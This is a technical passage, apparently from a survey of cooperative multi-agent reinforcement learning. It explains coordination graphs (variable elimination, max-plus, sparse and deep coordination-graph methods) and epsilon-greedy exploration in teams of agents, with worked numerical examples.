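The forward pass starts with agent 4, whose action appears only in $Q_2$ and $Q_4$. For each combination of actions by agents 2 and 3, agent 4 works out its best response and the payoff that response brings, $e_4(a_2,a_3) = \max_{a_4} [Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)]$:

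| $a_2, a_3$ | Agent 4 plays A | Agent 4 plays B | $e_4$ | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 + 3 = 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 | B |
| A, B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8 | B |
| B, A | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 5 | A |
| B, B | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 | B |

The table $e_4$ now replaces $Q_2$ and $Q_4$, and agent 4 leaves the graph. Agents 2 and 3 had no edge before, but $e_4$ depends on both of their actions, so they now share one. Agent 3 goes next, with $e_3(a_1,a_2) = \max_{a_3} [Q_3(a_1,a_3) + e_4(a_2,a_3)]$:

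| $a_1, a_2$ | Agent 3 plays A | Agent 3 plays B | $e_3$ | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 11 | B |
| A, B | 1 + 5 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 | B |
| B, A | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 9 | A |
| B, B | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 9 | A |

Only $Q_1$ and $e_3$ remain. If agent 1 plays A, agent 2 can reach $4 + 11 = 15$ with A or $0 + 7 = 7$ with B. If agent 1 plays B, agent 2 can reach $1 + 9 = 10$ with A or $3 + 9 = 12$ with B. Agent 2 therefore sends agent 1 the values 15 and 12, and agent 1 picks A.

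The backward pass determines the actions in reverse order. Agent 1 plays A, so agent 2 plays A. Agent 3's best response to these two actions is B. Agent 4's best response to A from agent 2 and B from agent 3 is B. The joint action A, A, B, B earns $4 + 5 + 3 + 3 = 15$, the highest total of all 16 joint actions. Agents 1 and 3 could raise their shared payoff from 3 to 4 by playing B and A, but the best total with agent 1 playing B is 12.

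The amount of computation depends on how many neighbours each agent has when it leaves the graph. The largest such number is the induced width, $w$. An agent with $w$ neighbours and $k$ actions must compare up to $k^{w+1}$ combinations, so computation grows exponentially with the induced width but not with the size of the team. For a ring of ten agents with six actions each, which has induced width 2, elimination examines $8 \times 216 + 36 + 6 = 1{,}770$ combinations instead of about 60 million. If every pair of the ten agents shares an edge, the first agent to leave has nine neighbours, and elimination is no faster than checking every joint action.

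The order of elimination does not change the answer, but it can greatly change the amount of computation. Take ten agents with six actions each, where one hub is linked to the other nine. If the outer agents are eliminated first, each compares 36 combinations. Eliminating the hub first requires a table with an entry for every joint action of the other nine, or about ten million entries. Finding the best order is NP-complete, but Kok and Vlassis note that good heuristics exist, such as removing the agent with the fewest neighbours first.

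An agent needs to communicate only with agents that share a table with it at some stage, and to observe only the parts of the state that its own payoffs depend on. The agents can do without messages if they all see the same state, know all the payoffs and use a common rule for ties, because each can then run the whole procedure itself. With messages, an agent may break a tie at random, since its neighbours learn its choice before they make theirs.

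### The greedy joint action as the most probable assignment

Variable elimination comes from probabilistic modelling, where it answers questions about networks of random variables. Kok and Vlassis state the connection as a duality. Take the payoffs of a coordination graph and define a probability for each joint action:

$$p(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\big(Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a})\big) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i e^{f_i(a_i)} \prod_{(i,j) \in E} e^{f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)}$$

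The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is an undirected graphical model, a distribution written as a product of factors that each involve only a few variables. Because the exponential function is increasing, the joint action with the highest team value is also the most probable. In the four-agent example, the joint action A, A, B, B has a value of 15 and the second-best, B, B, A, A, has a value of 12, so the first is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable.

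A team can treat action selection as finding the most probable assignment of a graphical model, which is a standard inference problem. The probabilities are the payoffs on another scale, not a measure of uncertainty about the world. This rescaling lets the team pick its actions with any algorithm for that problem. The team can also use the same elimination order to draw random joint actions from this distribution.

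### Max-plus messages

Max-plus (also called max-sum) is one of these borrowed algorithms, and it avoids the large tables of variable elimination. Every agent repeatedly sends each neighbour a message with one number for each of that neighbour's actions. The message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i} \Big\{ f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i, a_j) + \sum_{k \in \Gamma(i) \setminus j} \mu_{ki}(a_i) \Big\} + c_{ij},$$

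where $\Gamma(i) \setminus j$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours other than $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is a constant that keeps the numbers small. The message estimates how much the part of the team behind agent $i$ can earn for each action agent $j$ might take. Each agent then adds up its utility and its incoming messages and picks the action with the highest total:

$$g_i(a_i) = f_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \in \Gamma(i)} \mu_{ji}(a_i)$$

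If the graph is a tree (it has no cycles), the messages stop changing after finitely many steps, and $g_i(a_i)$ is exactly the best team value available when agent $i$ plays $a_i$. Removing $Q_4$ from the example leaves the chain 4–2–1–3. Agent 4 sends agent 2 the message (5, 2), where the two entries are the values for A and B. Agent 2 then sends agent 1 (9, 6), and agent 3 sends agent 1 (3, 4). Agent 1's totals are 12 and 10, so it plays A. The other three agents also reach a best total of 12, with the actions A, B and B. If several joint actions tie for the best value, the agents must announce their choices in a fixed order so that they settle on the same one.

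Cycles remove this guarantee, because a message can travel round a cycle back to its sender, which then counts it again as new information. With $Q_4$ restored, the agents start from messages of zero and send round the ring in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The message that returns to agent 1 is (15, 13) after one lap, (30, 28) after two and (45, 43) after three, although no joint action is worth more than 15. The usual remedy is to subtract the average of each message's entries from the message. The returning message is then (1, −1) on every lap, which still correctly favours A.

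Normalising does not always help. Suppose three neighbouring radio transmitters each choose channel A or B. Each pair earns 1 if its channels differ, and transmitter 1 earns an extra 0.5 on channel A. The best total is 2.5, for example with transmitter 1 on A and the others on B. At first, transmitter 1 favours A by 0.5. After the messages have gone once round the triangle in both directions, its two incoming messages each favour B by 0.5, so it switches to B. After the next lap both messages are neutral and it switches back to A, and this cycle repeats for ever. The other two transmitters are always indifferent. If they break ties in favour of A, the team alternates between A, A, A, which is worth 0.5, and B, A, A, which is worth 2.

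Kok and Vlassis therefore added an anytime version, which computes the actual team value of the current joint action from time to time and replaces the stored joint action only when the new one is better. In the transmitter example it would keep B, A, A, which is good but not optimal. The anytime version therefore prevents the team from losing good joint actions but doesn't guarantee that it finds the best one. It can also return a joint action at any time, whereas variable elimination produces nothing until its backward pass ends. The check takes more work when no central computer sees all the payoffs, because the agents must freeze their actions and add up the payoffs along a tree that connects them all.

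Kok and Vlassis compared variable elimination and max-plus on random graphs of 15 agents with cycles. With five actions per agent and an average of five neighbours, variable elimination took 23.8 seconds per joint action, while max-plus took about 10 milliseconds for 100 rounds of messages. With ten actions, variable elimination took almost six minutes and max-plus took 32 milliseconds, and variable elimination ran out of memory on most of the denser graphs. Variable elimination was faster when agents had fewer than about 2.5 neighbours on average. Plain max-plus found worse joint actions as the graphs became denser, and its choice alternated between good and bad ones within a single run. The anytime version came close to the optimum on all the test sets, though it needed more rounds on dense graphs.

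### Learning the payoffs from global or local errors

A team that learns must estimate the payoffs while it uses them. Coordinated Q-learning, which Guestrin and colleagues proposed in 2002, keeps one local function $Q_i$ per agent. Each function depends on the agent's own action and on those of its neighbours, and the team value is the sum of all of them. After each step, every agent applies the same correction:

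$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{a}') - Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) \Big]$$

Variable elimination computes the maximum. The agents compute $Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})$ by passing sums along the same graph with their actions held fixed. The term in brackets is the global error, the gap between the whole team's estimate and its target. Once an agent has this error, it can update its own function without knowing its neighbours' functions, and the agents may even use different kinds of networks. Guestrin and colleagues did not test this rule; their experiments used a related batch method on data from purely random actions.

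Sparse cooperative Q-learning replaces the global error with a local one. Kok and Vlassis (2004), in *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning*, assume that each agent receives its own reward $R_i$ and that the team reward is the sum of these:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha \Big[ R_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', \mathbf{a}^*) - Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) \Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the greedy joint action in the next state. Each agent uses its own share of that joint action's value. This share may be lower than the highest value in the agent's own table, because the best joint action for the team may not be the best one for that agent.

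The two rules can produce very different updates from the same step. Suppose two pairs of agents work on unrelated tasks in a game that ends after one step. The current estimates are 4 for the first pair and 6 for the second. The first pair earns 10 and the second earns nothing. The total reward equals the total estimate, so the global error is zero and coordinated Q-learning changes nothing. The other rule uses the local errors, which are 6 and −6, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it moves the estimates to 4.6 and 5.4.

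The local rule requires a separate reward $R_i$ for each agent, but in many tasks the environment returns only a single team reward.

A function over an agent and all its neighbours grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. In 2006, Kok and Vlassis therefore moved the values to the edges, so that each function covers two agents:

$$Q_{ij} \leftarrow Q_{ij} + \alpha \Big[ \frac{R_i}{|\Gamma(i)|} + \frac{R_j}{|\Gamma(j)|} + \gamma\, Q_{ij}(s', a_i^*, a_j^*) - Q_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j) \Big]$$

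One version splits each agent's reward equally among its edges, which is a guess, since one edge may have produced all of it. A second version first computes each agent's error and then divides it among that agent's edges.

### Two predators and twelve agents

The 2004 experiment put two predators and one prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. The predators catch the prey when both are next to it and exactly one of them steps onto its cell. Each then earns 37.5. A collision between predators costs each of them 50, an unsupported attempt costs 5 and any other step costs 0.5. Kok and Vlassis gave the sparse learner joint values only for states in which the predators were close to each other or both near the prey. After 500,000 episodes of learning, the average capture times in test runs without exploration were:

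| Method | Steps to capture | Stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 16.86 | 97,020 |
| Hand-written rules | 14.43 | none |
| Sparse cooperative Q-learning | 13.14 | 32,190 |
| Joint learner | 12.87 | 242,550 |

With 13% as many values, the sparse learner came within about 2% of the joint learner and learned faster. Kok and Vlassis suggest that the gap comes from states where coordination at a distance would have helped slightly.

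The independent learners never settled on one policy, because each kept changing its behavior while the other was learning. A predator that steps onto the prey's cell earns a reward or a large penalty depending on what its partner does, but it records both results in the same table entry. A fourth learning method, in which each predator's target averaged its own next value with its partner's, did even worse, at about 33 steps. With this method, a mistake one predator made while exploring also lowered the value of the action the other had taken.

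The 2006 test isolated the choice of a joint action. Twelve agents with four actions each, which makes about 17 million joint actions, played a game with a single state. On every edge of a random graph, one special pair of actions paid between 5 and 15. If only one of the two agents played its part of that pair, the edge paid nothing, and every other pair of actions paid between 0 and 10. Each method had 15,000 learning steps with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The table gives the reward of the learned joint action as a share of the best possible reward, by the average number of neighbours per agent:

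| Method | 1 to 2 neighbours | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Q-learning | 0.41 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Independent learners | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Best of the random joint actions tried | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Sparse, values on agents, elimination | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Sparse, values on edges, error per agent, max-plus | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
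| Sparse, values on edges, error per edge, max-plus | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The missing entries are for methods that would have taken more than a day to run. Local functions over all of an agent's neighbours did best where they were feasible, but on the densest graphs they would need 33,792 values, while edge-based functions need 440. Replacing elimination with anytime max-plus lowered the performance of the edge-based methods by at most about one percentage point.

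Coordinated Q-learning did no better than choosing at random. Kok and Vlassis explain that every local function received the whole team's reward, so the values blew up. The learning rate probably explains much of this. Each of the twelve functions moved by 0.2 times the global error, so their sum moved by 2.4 times the error. If a joint action came up twice in a row, its estimate would overshoot the target by 1.4 times the original error after the first update and miss by even more after the second. A learning rate below $1/12$ would have avoided the overshoot. The test therefore shows only that using the global error is risky with a large learning rate. VDN also passes a single error back through a sum, but it takes much smaller steps.

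Trying joint actions at random and remembering the best one beat independent learning at every density and nearly matched the weakest sparse method on the densest graphs. This works only because the game has one state and fixed rewards, so a single trial is enough to learn a joint action's reward.

In a harder test with several states, eight sensors had to track two moving targets, and at least three sensors had to focus on a target to hit it. A good hand-written policy earned a reward of about 38.5 per episode, after accounting for the reward lost to its exploratory actions. Edge-based sparse learning reached 28.9 with elimination, the joint learner 19.1 and independent learners 6.0. Payoffs for pairs of agents were useful even though the task needed three agents at a time, but no sparse method came close to the hand-written policy.

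### Deep Coordination Graphs

Tables limit all these methods to small state spaces. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2020), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, replaced them with neural networks. In their method, DCG, a recurrent network summarises each agent's history as a vector $h_i$. One network computes the utilities of all agents, and another computes the payoffs of all edges:

$$Q_{tot} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i f(a_i \mid h_i) + \frac{1}{2|E|} \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \Big( f'(a_i, a_j \mid h_i, h_j) + f'(a_j, a_i \mid h_j, h_i) \Big)$$

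Each edge's payoff is the average of two evaluations, one with each agent as the first input, so the numbering of the agents does not matter. Because all edges share the network $f'$, one pair's experience also trains the payoffs of every other pair. With a separate network for each edge, every pair would have to try its own combinations of actions.

The payoff network has one output per pair of actions, and Q-learning corrects only the output for the pair the agents played. With 13 actions per agent, as on some StarCraft II maps, it corrects one output in 169. DCG can therefore approximate the payoff table by a sum of $K$ products, each of a number for agent $i$'s action and a number for agent $j$'s. With $K = 1$, the network needs 26 outputs instead of 169.

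DCG finds the greedy joint action by running a fixed number of rounds of max-plus and keeping the best joint action found, as in the anytime version of max-plus. It trains on a global squared error, as QMIX does. The rounds run in parallel on a graphics processor, and the shape of the graph had little effect on the running time.

The main test was another hunting game, with eight agents and eight prey. Two adjacent agents that try to catch a prey together receive a reward of 10, and an agent that tries alone incurs a penalty. Without a penalty, VDN did as well as DCG. As the penalty grew, VDN became unreliable, and at 1.5 it failed completely. At 2, QMIX and independent learners also ended with a return of zero, while DCG with an edge between every pair of agents learned nearly optimal behaviour in every run. QTRAN learned the task too, but needed more data. Böhmer and colleagues attribute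 the failures to relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent's part of the best joint action looks poor because its value is averaged over its partners' other actions.

Fewer edges made DCG unreliable in this game. With a ring, a line or a star, some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs the early successful catches happened between agents that did not share an edge. No payoff function could then attribute the catch to the two agents' joint action, so the agents stopped trying, and pairs that did share an edge never earned a reward.

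In a second game, one agent could catch prey alone, but a coin toss at every step decided whether a catch gave a reward of 1 or -1. Only agents near a marker in one corner could see the result. Agents that acted only on their own observations could at best herd prey towards that corner. With DCG, one agent could watch the marker while the others hunted, because each payoff depends on both agents' histories. The messages therefore let agents share observations as well as coordinate simultaneous choices, and an agent that must act without communication can do neither.

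On StarCraft II, DCG performed about as well as VDN on almost all maps. With a state-dependent term added in training, DCG matched QMIX overall, though it did clearly better on one very hard map and worse on another. Böhmer and colleagues conclude that these maps probably do not involve much relative overgeneralisation, so modelling payoffs for pairs of agents added little.

### Sparser, non-linear and implicit graphs

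An edge between every pair means that the number of messages grows with the square of the team. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, choose the edges anew at every step. Their method, CASEC, scores an edge by how much agent $i$'s payoff varies with agent $j$'s action, using the action of agent $i$ for which this variance is largest:

$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a_i} \operatorname{Var}_{a_j} \big[ q_{ij}(a_i, a_j) \big]$$

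In the matching game, going left gives a payoff of 10 or 0 depending on the partner, a variance of 25, and going right gives 0 or 8, a variance of 16. The edge's score is the larger variance, 25. If agent $i$'s payoff were 3 for one action and 5 for the other regardless of what agent $j$ did, the score would be 0 and agent $i$ would not need the edge to choose well. CASEC keeps a fixed share of the edges with the highest scores and runs max-sum on those. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that dropping an edge leaves the two agents' choices unchanged, and the bound rises as the score falls.

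On their six coordination tasks, CASEC sent 30% to 90% fewer messages. With 15 sensors tracking three targets, it kept a tenth of the edges and found more targets than DCG. When the researchers removed edges from the trained DCG model, its results did not change, so its payoffs had not been affecting its choices. DCG did better on a task in which groups of agents must reach a goal at the same moment. These reductions count only the max-sum messages. CASEC must still evaluate every pair's payoffs to score the edges, and each payoff depends on two agents' histories.

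CASEC clearly beat DCG on two StarCraft II maps, but sparsity was not the main reason. CASEC also computes its payoffs from learned descriptions of what each action does. A version that used these descriptions and kept every edge learned more slowly but reached about the same final performance. CASEC's sparse graphs can still contain cycles, so the chosen joint action may not be the best one.

*Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a mixing network that, unlike QMIX's, takes payoffs as well as utilities as inputs. As in QMIX, hypernetworks generate the network's weights from the state. Max-sum works only on sums, so it cannot maximise the network's output directly. The activation function is a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope $\alpha$ and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output for an input $z$ is the larger of $\alpha z$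 and $z$. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, the whole network equals the maximum of many linear functions, one for each way of setting the slopes. The team can run max-sum on each linear function separately and keep the best result.

A network with 32 hidden units has over four billion settings of the slopes, so Kang and colleagues also propose a shortcut. It starts with all units at slope 1, finds the best joint action for that setting, checks which slopes this joint action produces, and repeats with those slopes until nothing changes. This finds only a local optimum. Even searching every setting is exact only if max-sum solves each linear problem exactly, which is not guaranteed on the complete graphs they use.

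*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) removes the joint maximisation. An attention module gives every pair of agents a weight between 0 and 1, which serves as a soft edge. A graph neural network then mixes the agents' encoded observations along these edges. In one version, each agent chooses its action from the resulting mixture, which requires communication during execution. In the other, only the critic, the network that estimates values during training, uses the graph, and the agents later act alone. Both versions train by adjusting the policy directly. Every step is differentiable, so the graph can be learned from the reward, whereas DCG needs the designer to supply one. However, without explicit payoffs, the agents have no team value from which to compute a greedy joint action, so a designer cannot check their choices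 against an exact maximum as Kok and Vlassis did for max-plus.

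## Exploring by randomising each agent's action separately

In most implementations, the team explores by per-agent randomisation, in which a separate draw for each agent decides whether it acts randomly. The main alternative is team-level randomisation, in which a single draw decides for the whole team, which plays a uniformly random joint action with probability $\varepsilon$.

### The procedure and its schedules

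In their 2020 account of QMIX, Rashid and colleagues give the procedure in full. At each time step of a training episode:

1. Each agent computes a utility for every action.
2. Each agent looks up the current $\varepsilon$, which depends only on how long training has lasted.
3. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$ the agent takes the action with the highest utility, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. Every agent makes its own draw.
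4. The team carries out the resulting joint action, and the replay buffer stores it with the reward and the next state.

After each episode, the learner takes one gradient step on a batch of 32 stored episodes. A random choice can be the greedy action, so with five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ an agent takes a non-greedy action in 4% of steps. Each agent's network receives the last action the agent took, since that action may have been random.

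Rashid and colleagues call per-agent randomisation an implementation detail that QMIX does not require, but they treat it as essential that each agent's greedy action depends only on its own utilities.

Both QMIX papers use the same schedule, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018. The value of $\varepsilon$ falls in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 time steps and then stays at 0.05:

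$$\varepsilon(t) = \max\Big(0.05,\ 1 - 0.95\,\frac{t}{50{,}000}\Big)$$

Lowering $\varepsilon$ gradually like this is called annealing. Halfway through, at step 25,000, each agent still picks a random action in just over half of its steps. The early, nearly random play affects learning well after annealing ends, because the buffer holds the latest 5,000 episodes. If an episode lasts 50 steps, annealing ends after 1,000 episodes, at step 50,000, but the first episode stays in the buffer until about step 250,000.

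Kok and Vlassis kept $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.2 in their 2006 experiments, as they had in 2004. A fixed rate keeps supplying data on alternative actions, but the team never stops making random moves. In the 12-agent game they therefore tested the greedy joint action after every learning step. At this rate, a single random draw for the whole team of 12 would leave every agent acting greedily in 80% of steps, while separate draws for each agent would do so in only 7%.

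The 2004 predators also explored without any randomness, because Kok and Vlassis started every payoff at 75, the most the two predators could earn together at the end of an episode. An untried pair of actions therefore looked at least as good as any they had tried, so the predators tested it even when they chose greedily. In the 2006 game the values started at zero and no reward was negative, so untried actions had no such advantage and the agents depended on random moves.

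### Why designers use it

Per-agent randomisation needs no communication between agents. Each agent needs only its own random number generator and a count of the training steps so far, and the computation per agent does not grow with team size.

Randomising each agent's action separately also suits monotonic team values particularly well. If agent 1 acts randomly, monotonicity ensures that each teammate's highest-utility action is still its best choice according to the team's estimates. The step therefore tests agent 1's random action alongside the best response the team currently knows. In the matching game, by contrast, if one agent randomly goes right while its partner goes left, they earn nothing, even though both going right would earn 8. Such mismatches can also occur when agents compute their joint action by passing messages.

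A fixed $\varepsilon$ gives every joint action a positive probability. It can therefore meet the condition that *An Experimental Study of Different Approaches to Reinforcement Learning* gives for a joint learner to converge, which is that the team keeps trying every joint action in every state. This guarantee has little practical value for large teams. With ten agents, five actions each and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a particular joint action in which all ten agents deviate from their greedy actions has a probability of $10^{-20}$ per step.

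Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from data collected with random actions. Targets that sum several steps of reward, such as those in the PyMARL2 library, lose part of this advantage because the later rewards include the effects of later random actions.

### Per-agent and team-level randomisation in numbers

Suppose each of $n$ agents has $k$ actions, and learning depends on one particular joint action in which $m$ agents deviate from their greedy actions while the rest keep theirs. The probability of playing it at a given step is

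$$\underbrace{\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\Big)^{m}\Big(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\Big)^{n-m}}_{\text{per-agent}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{k^{n}}}_{\text{team-level}}.$$

With five actions, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and two deviating agents, the probabilities are:

| Agents | Per-agent randomisation | Team-level randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 (once in 10,000 steps) | 0.002 (once in 500 steps) |
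| 3 | 0.000096 (once in 10,400) | 0.0004 (once in 2,500) |
| 4 | 0.000092 (once in 10,900) | 0.00008 (once in 12,500) |
| 5 | 0.000088 (once in 11,300) | 0.000016 (once in 62,500) |
| 10 | 0.000072 (once in 13,900) | 0.000000005 (once in 195 million) |

Team-level randomisation is twenty times better than per-agent randomisation for two agents, about equal for four and useless for ten. Per-agent randomisation gets only slightly worse as the team grows, because each extra agent usually takes its greedy action.

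Team-level randomisation does better when many agents must deviate at once. With ten agents and per-agent randomisation, a particular deviation by one agent occurs about once in 144 steps, and each additional deviating agent makes it 96 times rarer. A particular deviation by three agents occurs once in 1.3 million steps, by four once in 128 million, and by five once in about 12 billion. Team-level randomisation produces each non-greedy joint action once in 195 million steps, however many agents deviate, so it is better from five deviating agents upwards, though neither method is practical at that point.

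These figures assume that the other agents must act greedily, for example because eight robots have to keep an aisle clear while two try to lift a crate together. If the other eight robots' actions don't affect the lift, team-level randomisation produces the right pair of actions once in 500 steps at any team size, and per-agent randomisation does so once in 10,000. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how many agents must change their actions together and whether the rest must keep acting greedily.

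In their game with 12 agents and four actions each, Kok and Vlassis left out the joint learner partly because an exploratory action drawn for the whole team at once would match the best joint action only about once in 17 million draws. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 15,000 learning steps, the chance of drawing it at all is about 0.02%. If each agent randomises separately, a particular deviation by two of the 12 agents would come up about seven times in the same 15,000 steps. This helps only if the team can improve through changes by one or two agents at a time.

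### Schedules that fade to zero

The fading schedule of Singh and colleagues, in which $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $c/t$ over $t$ visits to a state, keeps a single agent trying every action infinitely often but fails for a team with per-agent randomisation. If two agents must deviate together, the probability at visit $t$ is at most $(c/kt)^2$. Over infinitely many visits, the expected number of trials is at most

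$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \Big(\frac{c}{k\,t}\Big)^2 = \frac{c^2}{k^2}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $k = 5$ this is 0.016, so as long as the greedy joint action stays the same, at most about one training run in sixty would ever try the deviation, however long the runs lasted. A team that made a single draw for all its agents on the same schedule would keep trying the deviation, because the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, though the trials would become extremely rare.

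Per-agent randomisation can meet the condition if $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $c/t^{1/n}$. For ten agents, this decline is very slow. With $c = 0.5$, each agent would still randomise in 12.6% of steps after a million visits to the same state. QMIX stops lowering $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, which avoids the question of how fast it can shrink to zero but means that agents never stop taking some random actions.

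Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, explain that gradually lowering the exploration rate can still help independent learners to coordinate, because it reduces the number of steps in which several agents explore at once. They add that this does not ensure a good outcome, and that choosing how fast to lower the rate takes a lot of knowledge about the task.

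### How often the whole team acts greedily

An $\varepsilon$ that looks small for one agent can be large for a team. Matignon and colleagues define the global exploration as the probability that at least one agent explores:

$$\psi = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

When each agent acts randomly with probability $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no agent does so in 60% of steps with 10 agents, but in only 25% of steps with 27 agents, the largest team in the StarCraft II tests of Rashid and colleagues. The team therefore rarely sees the results of greedy behaviour over many consecutive steps. With 10 agents, 20 consecutive steps without any random action occur about once in 28,000 attempts.

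How much random actions matter depends on whether the team can recover from a mistake. In one StarCraft II battle, three long-range units must keep retreating from five melee units while shooting at them, for at least 100 steps. With three agents, the chance of 100 steps without a random move is about one in five million, so training almost never includes a full run without one. QMIX agents with a recurrent layer still learned the manoeuvre effectively. An occasional wrong step is evidently not fatal there, but it would be in a task where the episode ends if one robot lets go of a load.

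A designer can keep the share of steps in which at least one agent randomises constant by lowering $\varepsilon$ as the team grows. To hold that share at 10%, $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.0105 with 10 agents and 0.0039 with 27. But with 27 agents and five actions each, two particular agents would then play a given pair of non-greedy actions only about once in 1.6 million steps, compared with once in 10,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. No value of $\varepsilon$ both lets a large team act greedily in most steps and tries pairs of non-greedy actions often.

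### Alter-exploration: learning from teammates' random moves

An agent's random actions also distort what its teammates learn. Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. They describe a vicious circle in which agents mistake a teammate's exploration for a change of policy, adapt to it too quickly and so disrupt the others' learning.

A version of the warehouse example shows how this can undo a good policy. Suppose lifting the crate takes ten robots. Robot 1 can sort parcels, which earns the team 4, or lift, which earns 10 if the other nine also lift and 0 otherwise. Its teammates have all learned to lift and do anything else only when they randomise. Each has two actions, so it fails to lift with probability $\varepsilon/2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, all nine lift in 80% of steps, so robot 1 earns the team 8.0 on average by lifting. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, all nine lift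 in only 39% of steps, and the average falls to 3.9, slightly less than sorting earns. An independent learner would therefore switch to sorting, although its teammates' policies have not changed. The others' lifts would then usually fail, giving them reason to stop lifting too.

Matignon and colleagues review several changes to independent Q-learning that make it less sensitive to such noise. Suppose robot 1's estimate for lifting is 10 and one lift fails because a teammate made a random move. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary Q-learning lowers the estimate to 9. Two of the alternatives treat the failure differently:

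- Distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, raises estimates but never lowers them, so the estimate stays at 10. With an added rule for choosing among equally good joint actions, it provably finds an optimal policy in tasks without randomness of their own. If the crate slips half the time whatever the robots do, it still estimates 10, although lifting is worth only 5.
- Hysteretic Q-learning, by Matignon and colleagues, lowers estimates with a smaller learning rate than it uses to raise them. With rates of 0.1 and 0.01, the failure lowers the estimate to 9.9. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the estimate for lifting would settle around 8.6, well above sorting. With the slipping crate it would settle around 9.1, which is also too high.

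Both methods cope with teammates' noise by being optimistic, but an optimistic learner cannot easily tell a teammate's mistake from bad luck in the task itself. Matignon and colleagues also mention that agents could all explore or all exploit at the same time, which would avoid mixing random and greedy actions. The agents would need some way to synchronise, such as a shared random seed.

Methods that learn a team value are partly protected from the effects of teammates' random actions, because they train on the joint action that occurred. If nine robots lift and one sorts, the failed lift changes the estimated value of that joint action, not the value of all ten lifting. This works fully only if the team value can represent the two joint actions separately. A monotonic value often cannot, so the failures lower its estimate of the best joint action, a form of relative overgeneralisation.

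### Covering pairs of actions instead of joint actions

If the team value is a sum of payoffs for pairs of agents, the learner doesn't need to see every joint action. When each agent independently picks one of $k$ actions uniformly at random, any two agents that share a payoff play a given pair of actions with probability $1/k^2$, whatever the size of the team. With five actions each, that is 4% of steps, and every step tests one pair of actions for each such pair of agents.

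The number of random steps needed to see every pair of actions on every edge therefore grows very slowly with the number of agents. With ten agents, five actions each, a single state and an edge between every two agents, the chance that any pair of actions on any of the 45 edges is still missing after 285 steps is below 1%. With 27 agents and 351 edges, 336 steps are enough to bring that chance below 1%, although the number of joint actions rises from about ten million to more than $10^{18}$.

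Trying every pair of actions on each edge does not reveal every payoff, because the team observes only the total reward. To separate the edges' contributions, the learner needs at least as many different observations as there are independent unknowns. A ring of ten agents has 250 payoff entries but only about 200 independent unknowns, because different sets of entries can produce the same totals. It therefore needs at least about 200 steps, even if rewards contain no noise. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of edges, which is much slower than exponential growth.

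The argument depends on a high $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, per-agent randomisation produces a particular pair of non-greedy actions in only 0.01% of steps, or about 100 times per million. QMIX anneals $\varepsilon$ to this value over the first 50,000 steps, during which such a pair comes up about 700 times. But those early trials take place in the states that nearly random play reaches, so if a pair of actions matters only late in a well-played episode, few of the trials happen where it matters.

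In 2002, Guestrin and colleagues tested learning from purely random actions on a simulated computer network. Each machine is good, faulty or dead, and either idle, running a job or just finished with one. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. Each machine has an agent that decides at each step whether to reboot it. Rebooting repairs the machine but loses any running job. The team earns a reward of 1 for every completed job. With $n$ machines there are $9^n$ states and $2^n$ joint actions.

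The agents collected data by acting at random in $40n$ episodes of 15 steps each, or $600n$ samples. Guestrin and colleagues kept the episodes short so that the states the network eventually reaches under random rebooting would not dominate the data. They then applied least-squares policy iteration, which repeatedly fits a value function to one fixed set of samples and improves the policy. In each round, it replaces the recorded next action with the one the current policy would choose, which it computes by variable elimination. It can therefore reuse random data to evaluate much better policies.

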